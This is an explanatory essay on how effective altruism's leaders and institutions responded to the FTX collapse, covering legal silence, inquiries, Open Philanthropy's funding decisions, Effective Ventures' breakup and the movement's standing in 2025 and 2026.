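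Jonas V gave the event nearly four times the probability that Metaculus did, and it happened. That is some evidence that he was better informed, but one event is not enough to tell judgement from luck. He was also expecting hacks or bad investments, and it never occurred to him that FTX might be failing to keep customers' money separate from its own, because he didn't know that financial rules usually require this. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. He also misremembered his forecast at first, writing that the 10% had excluded losses to customers, and corrected this after checking his records.

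These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that EA leaders should have seen the fraud coming, but a much weaker excuse for how closely the movement tied itself to Bankman-Fried. A 5% chance each year that an exchange will lose its customers' money is alarming when its founder is also the movement's most famous donor. Jonas V wrote that some people had argued against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund and against closer ties with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill also pushed for a separate name, but he told Clearer Thinking that he did so because a foundation should not share a brand with a company, especially a crypto company.

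The information was also badly scattered. Jonas V told one person about several of his worries, including that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them. He took some concerns to CEA's community health team, which he described as under-resourced. MacAskill thought that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that it would have helped much more to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A prospective partner can ask about all three. Another commenter asked what checks Beckstead had made before taking charge of the foundation, and whether anyone on the Future Fund's team had asked about FTX's board. MacAskill did not answer there.

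### Why the explanations came late

In a post on 18 November 2022, Karnofsky said he expected to take weeks or months to share his reflections on the collapse. He wanted to wait because his immediate reactions tend not to hold up, journalists and hostile readers would be paying less attention later, and he would find it easier to be candid when he was not rushing. He was also busy deciding how to help people who had lost their funding. He published his main reflections four months later, six days after TIME's report, in a comment under his old post. One reader complained that they deserved a post of their own.

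MacAskill took seventeen months to explain himself at length in public. By his own account, he drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his personal lawyers strongly opposed his speaking publicly, and his advisers thought things would be clearer by January. He had another draft ready in March 2023, but by then EV had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz objected that his public statements might influence what other witnesses said. As he remembers it, the firm told him that his draft nearly made it consider resigning. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge the risk.

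This explains his silence up to the autumn of 2023, when Mintz finished. He then waited for EV to settle with the FTX estate, which it did in December. After that he travelled for two months, and a podcast host's schedule delayed him by another month. He wrote that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been.

EV restricted everyone else who worked there as well, because its projects shared legal entities and a careless remark by someone at one project could expose all of them to a lawsuit. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for anything they said publicly about FTX. By February 2023 they needed it only for comments on EV's legal structure or relationship with FTX. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been fairly confident the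 policy was too cautious but lacked the time to work out which parts they could safely drop. He thought it had "seriously worsened" the community's attempts to understand what had happened and had somewhat reduced trust in prominent figures, but he was unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake.

Commenters under MacAskill's post argued about whether the lawyers had been right. One, Denis, had spent twenty years at a multinational company and thought silence was best for the movement as well as for MacAskill, because any early statement would have looked defensive. Another, Jason, agreed that the advice suited an individual with serious legal exposure but thought it suited a charity less well, because a charity's lawyers tend to give too little weight to the health of the community around it. He also pointed out that companies in a scandal usually get rid of everyone close to it immediately,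 guilty or not. Effective altruists had declined to do this to MacAskill and Beckstead because it would be unfair and would not uncover the truth. Jason thought they could not then also refuse an investigation meant to uncover it.

*FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss 2023) reports a survey of the community that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA, ran with CEA in December 2022. Respondents' average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower than they recalled it being at the start of November, and the median had fallen from 8 to 7. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about the leaders of EA's central organisations, the organisations themselves, or the community and its norms. Over 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, although majorities still trusted its organisations. Respondents tended to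 agree that the community had responded well, though about a third were neutral.

That last question was about the community as a whole, so the answers don't amount to approval of what the leaders did. After a shock, people's memories of how satisfied they used to be are also unreliable, and anyone who had left in disgust was less likely to fill in the survey. More importantly, the survey took place about a month after the collapse, so it cannot show how another sixteen months of waiting for MacAskill affected trust. The evidence on that is only anecdotal. One forum member wrote in the spring of 2023 that they and others they knew had been stepping back from the community, partly because so many leaders were not discussing reform in public.

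### What the inquiries covered

Effective Ventures announced the result of the Mintz investigation in December 2023. The firm had conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any trustee, employee or project leader at EV had known about the fraud. EV did not publish the report, saying this could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privileges. The finding is credible, since nothing in the public record contradicts it, but outsiders have to trust EV's account of an investigation it paid for. EV did not say whether Mintz had examined how its leaders dealt with the complaints of 2018.

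The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales and is independent of EV, published the findings of a formal inquiry into EV's British charity that ran from December 2022 to May 2024. It found no improper conduct by the trustees and was satisfied that they had ringfenced the money from the FTX Foundation. But two trustees also had connections with the foundation, and it was not always clear which body they were acting for. The charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, though the regulator saw no evidence that anyone had mismanaged one. The inquiry concerned how the charity protected itself and its money, and did not cover whether MacAskill should have listened to Mac Aulay.

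Rebecca Kagan wanted an inquiry into that kind of question. She resigned from the board of EV's American charity in 2023, and wrote the following spring that she had left over significant disagreements with the board and EA's leaders about their actions before and after the collapse. She believed that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and shown no interest in reform once the fraud came out. She described EV's own investigation as narrow and mainly about its legal exposure, and called for an external one with public results. Her charge is hard to assess because she gave no names or examples, but she had sat on the board during the aftermath and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

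Robinson answered later in 2024 that he was not convinced such an investigation was worth the cost. EV had already spent more than $750,000 on legal fees for Mintz and related work. He thought people with useful information would share it only in confidence, so an investigator could not publish enough to persuade sceptics. Others doubted that an investigation would teach anyone much. One forum member argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud no matter who hears them, so the movement should build a better system. Another replied that a detailed account of how the rumours had failed was the best argument for building one.

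Nobody appears to have carried out the investigation that Kagan asked for. Robinson's point about confidentiality is a strong argument against an inquiry into everything that went wrong, but a weaker one against a narrow inquiry. The emails that TIME saw presumably still exist, and MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky could ask someone independent to read their correspondence from 2018 and 2019 and report whether anyone had told them that Bankman-Fried lied.

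## What they said it meant for longtermism and AI safety

EA's leaders said that longtermist projects would have less money, that the movement's reputation and institutions had suffered, and that work on AI and other long-term dangers was still worth doing. Each claim can be true without the others; for example, a charity can lose its main donor and its reputation and still be right about its cause.

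### Less money and a higher bar

Karnofsky's post of 10 November 2022 was mostly about money. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had nothing invested in FTX, but he expected it to have far more proposals to consider if the FTX Foundation stopped paying. It would then raise its funding bar, the standard a proposal must meet to receive a grant, and fund a smaller share of proposals. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk that year, partly because shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen, while the longtermist community was growing.

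These pressures combine. A hypothetical funder that can afford 50 out of 100 equally expensive proposals accepts half of them. If 50 more arrive and it can now afford only 40, it accepts 27%, although none of the proposals has got worse.

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and EA community growth because Karnofsky did not yet know how much the bar for funding would rise. He hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments and still make some urgent grants, especially small ones. He wrote that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

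The Future Fund's grantees were in a worse position, since much of their promised money would probably never arrive. Beckstead and his colleagues had resigned and could help them only in a personal capacity. Wiblin sympathised with people who had quit their jobs expecting this money. He hoped other donors could "temporarily fill the gap" until funding settled at a new level, so he doesn't seem to have expected anyone to replace the lost money permanently.

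Karnofsky's readers disagreed about how much of the funding gap Open Philanthropy should fill. One wanted it to spend considerably more on longtermist work over the next year or so. Another objected that a project was not good just because FTX had funded it, and preferred three-month exit grants to keeping weak projects alive through a recession. A third pointed out that the people, ideas and vetting were still there and only the money had gone, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about.

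Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, posted on 30 January, that the pause had ended by about the new year. His team had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, and some from FTX-linked funders, by asking which of two grants they would make if they could make only one. They then worked out how much they could spend. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% in about 50. Karnofsky sorted the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that would let spending roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace.

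About 40% of the money in those 18 months had gone to grants that would clearly pass the new bar, and another 30% to grants that would pass under some conditions, for instance if they took little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would qualify, and he added that this did not make the other 45% "bad". A forum member counted 142 published grants worth about $235 million over the period, so 45% of that comes to a little over $100 million.

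Karnofsky nevertheless expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist funding to be "flat or up" in the coming years, because so many good proposals now had no other funder. By the forum member's count, Open Philanthropy had been giving about $13 million a month, while the Future Fund had committed about $27 million a month in its first six months. The comparison is rough, since the count may miss unpublished grants and the Future Fund also made investments. But a flat budget at Open Philanthropy could not have replaced the fund. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the collapse had left "a sizable funding gap" in pandemic prevention and AI risk. By then, its own assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss.

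The old bar may also have been unusually low. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that 2022 was Open Philanthropy's biggest year so far, with over $650 million in recommended grants across all causes and a significant expansion of longtermist grantmaking. Some projects that missed out on grants in 2023 might not have got one a few years earlier either.

Outsiders could not check where the new bar was, because Karnofsky defined it by reference to particular grants and did not publish the ranking. The commenter weeatquince asked him to release it, as funders in global health do, so that founders would know what to aim for and other donors could spot gaps. Others replied that people would read the tiers as verdicts on whole organisations. Karnofsky also gave no figure for the grants from FTX-linked funders, so readers could not tell how many of those projects deserved rescuing.

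### The name and the institutions

In his March 2023 comment, Karnofsky wrote that EA was not "a great brand for wide public outreach". He said it put global health, catastrophic risks and longtermism under one label, which confused people and struck many as self-righteous and "punchable". He still called himself an effective altruist and wanted to keep the name for people who like to think hard about which problems matter most. For everyone else, he preferred communities and professional networks built around a single cause, such as AI risk. He also valued building communities less than before, including single-cause communities, because one of community building's biggest apparent successes had turned out to be "a harm story".

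MacAskill came to nearly the opposite view of the name in April 2024. Many people wanted to dissociate themselves from EA, and he thought this would mean less work on the world's most important problems. So he wanted those who believed in the ideas to defend them under the EA name, even when they faced unfair criticism.

He also wanted people and organisations to have more clearly separate roles. His own posts at EV and the Future Fund had made it hard for him to speak up for EA after the collapse, and he wished he had begun enlarging EV's board and moving off it as early as 2017 or 2018. But he had come to think that somebody should "own" managing the movement, and that it should be CEA, because otherwise nobody would provide the services that everyone in the movement benefits from. This is compatible with separating roles if he wanted to split up legal risk and overlapping jobs, but not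 if he wanted to stop the whole movement from depending on one organisation.

Effective Ventures had already decided to split up, and it announced that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can (which asks people to pledge 10% of their income) and its other projects would become independent, probably within two years. In December 2023 its two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures said the money had come either from FTX or from donors who supported using it this way, so new donors would not be paying for the settlement.

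EV's structure had made it easy to start new projects, but its management had not kept up with its growth. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who covered all the British projects and had no full-time counterpart in America. It also had no policy for what to do if one project put the others at risk.

The separation took longer than EV expected. In early 2026, CEA was the last project left inside EV and hoped to leave by the middle of the year (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026). Robinson, who now ran CEA, had meanwhile merged it with EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, and increased its staff from 42 to 66 in a year. These changes left the movement with fewer shared legal liabilities and a stronger centre, roughly as MacAskill had recommended.

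Decentralising the money is harder. Jason, the commenter who had doubted EV's legal caution, wrote under MacAskill's post that EV had only one donor that really mattered, Open Philanthropy, which was practically an insider. CEA wants to reduce the movement's dependence on a single funder. But in early 2026 three of the four EA Funds, including the Long Term Future Fund, were operating at a minimal level until CEA could find people to run them.

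In its March 2025 strategy, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also decided to keep its name, and it ruled out splitting up or winding down. Outside CEA, though, events went more the way Karnofsky had wanted. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. He attributed this to rapid progress in AI, so it probably would have happened to some extent without FTX's collapse.

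In the same essay MacAskill complained that much of EA had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX, asking what was good for the brand instead of what was true and important. He thought this had failed even as public relations. According to CEA's review, its efforts to improve EA's image among outsiders had not yet had much effect, and the image seemed to have stabilised for other reasons, which partly supports his view. But CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and ended it with three, against a target of seven, so its effort was too small to show that brand work is useless.

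### Was longtermist work still worth doing?

The leaders mostly asserted, without arguing for it, that the collapse did not weaken the case for longtermism and AI safety. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy "remains committed" to its longtermist areas but did not explain why. They could easily have made the argument, since whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe does not depend on whether a donor who worried about it stole money.

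A newcomer to the EA Forum called oivavoi commented on Wiblin's post the day it appeared, saying the collapse should shake people's confidence in longtermism. Effective altruists had inspired oivavoi to go vegan, but the movement's turn to longtermism had put them off. They argued that people who are sure of their own intelligence and good intentions tend to miss obvious things, as EA had when it courted a crypto billionaire in a tax haven. In oivavoi's view, EA was making a similar mistake by favouring "imagined future AI overlords" over climate change and the world's poor.

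This is a better objection to longtermist grantmaking than to arguments about AI, because it does not show that any particular argument is wrong. Longtermist donors have to trust somebody's judgement, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented. Karnofsky said in January 2023 that ideally his team would estimate each grant's value per dollar, but that every attempt he had seen gave answers he did not trust enough to act on. His team relied heavily on intuition instead. Intuition about people had just failed badly at the other large longtermist funder, and Karnofsky seems to have seen the connection, because two months later he wanted Open Philanthropy to give more weight to vague misgivings and be warier of people who might be bad actors.

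AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, as MacAskill noted in October 2025, and its risks have become harder to dismiss as imaginary. He was now worried that EA would either fade as AI safety grew or retreat to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that it instead work towards a good outcome for society as a whole from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. This would include neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion and the danger of a small group using AI to seize power. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional ones, rising to 30% or more.

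MacAskill conceded that these areas could not yet take in many people. He also conceded that his main arguments would look weak to anyone who thought an AI takeover was very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than anything else. FTX plays little part in his case for the new priorities.

### "Good people" and AI companies

FTX had more effect on his view of AI companies. In his 2024 reflections he wrote that it is not enough for a company to be run by "good people", and that outsiders should predict its behaviour from its incentives and governance. He cited Eugene Soltes's book *Why They Do It*, which found that white-collar criminals often had good reputations before their crimes. He said in a brief aside that he had this particularly in mind with AI companies, though recent events had shown how hard it is to make governance a real check on power. He was probably referring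 to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

FTX is strong evidence that a reputation for good character does not protect customers, but weaker evidence that a proper board and a risk department would have protected them. Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues took part in the fraud, and neither an audit nor a leading investment firm had exposed it. A board that got its information from the same executives might have missed it too. An independent finance chief would have had a better chance of noticing where customers' deposits went.

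AI companies also differ from FTX in that they might do enormous harm while obeying the law and keeping their boards and investors fully informed. Bankman-Fried was hiding a crime and could not have carried on if people had known about it. In a Fortune opinion piece, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had warned investors at length, before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Disclosing such risks has not stopped anyone from building more powerful AI.

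EV, whose oversight fell behind its growth without any fraud of its own, may be the better comparison for a well-meaning company.

A commenter called titotal drew a different lesson under MacAskill's post. Bankman-Fried had wanted to use a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, to fix content moderation on Twitter, and titotal thought that taking this seriously showed that effective altruists were bad at seeing through technology hype, which would be a bad sign for their dealings with AI companies. Wiblin replied that the idea had sounded "daft" when Bankman-Fried explained it to him, but that he had been reluctant to dismiss it because Bankman-Fried knew more about blockchains. He still thought it was a good habit to be slow to dismiss ideas from people who know more. Another commenter objected, fairly, that one silly idea doesn't prove much about a whole movement. But Wiblin's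 habit is risky with AI, because many of the people who know most about the technology work for the companies selling it.

MacAskill went further in an interview recorded in February 2026 and published as *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026). He worried that a handful of people inside AI companies were deciding how AI systems behave. He argued that any single actor with total power would probably have the wrong moral views, and that a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country in charge of superintelligence. These arguments are similar in spirit to his lesson from FTX, but we can't judge whether they are true from the failure of a badly run exchange.

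### EA's standing in 2025 and 2026

By its own measures, the movement has recovered. CEA reported that participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate falls in the two previous years. Some of that growth came from offering more, such as nine EA Summits instead of three, though like-for-like spending barely rose overall. Wiblin, summarising the MacAskill interview, put donations through effective giving at about $1.8 billion, up 40–50% in a year. In August 2026, *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* (Pearl, 2026) cited a slightly higher figure from the Financial Times, about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told the newspaper that his organisation had taken "a hit from FTX" but had "more than recovered".

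None of these totals lists AI safety separately from causes such as malaria nets, so they cannot show whether AI safety has regained the funding it lost when the Future Fund collapsed. Funding prospects do look much better than in 2022. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed the 10% pledge, according to Pearl, and the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their fortunes. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and analysts had expected the listing to add $15 billion a year to American giving, though much of that may go to causes unrelated to EA.

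If even a small part of the wealth of Anthropic's shareholders goes to AI safety, the funding shortage that Karnofsky planned for will be over. The movement would then depend again on new fortunes from one young industry. A repeat of FTX seems unlikely, because this time there are many donors and a listed company has to publish accounts. But these donors' wealth will rise and fall together, and AI safety groups may find it awkward to criticise a company whose shareholders pay their salaries. Personal ties complicate this further, since Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy to work full-time on AI safety, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

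MacAskill wrote in 2024 that FTX gave people "an enormous stick to hit EA with". Since then, the most powerful people to attack EA have mostly done so on other grounds. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration began denouncing the movement in September 2026. Gold (2026) described a pro-AI meme campaign in which the administration made effective altruists the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

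The officials' complaint was about AI "doom". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, by Forlini (2026), explains that many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies and fear that AI could destroy humanity, while the administration wants to avoid regulation and stay ahead of China. Forlini also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the fear, correct or not, is no longer limited to effective altruists.

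FTX still comes up in opinion writing. Scharpf accused Silicon Valley of using EA to excuse reckless money-making, and noted that *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about the fraud, came out on the day of Anthropic's listing. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused the Silicon Valley elite of embracing EA to justify hoarding wealth. These critics think EA is too convenient for technology billionaires, whereas the administration thinks it hinders their industry.

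Some people have defended EA by name, as MacAskill asked. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, said in an opinion piece, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), that most people familiar with its ideas support it. But in another sympathetic opinion piece, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) thought that much of the movement was keeping quiet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by many accounts a key figure in EA's early days but now denies any link to it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).
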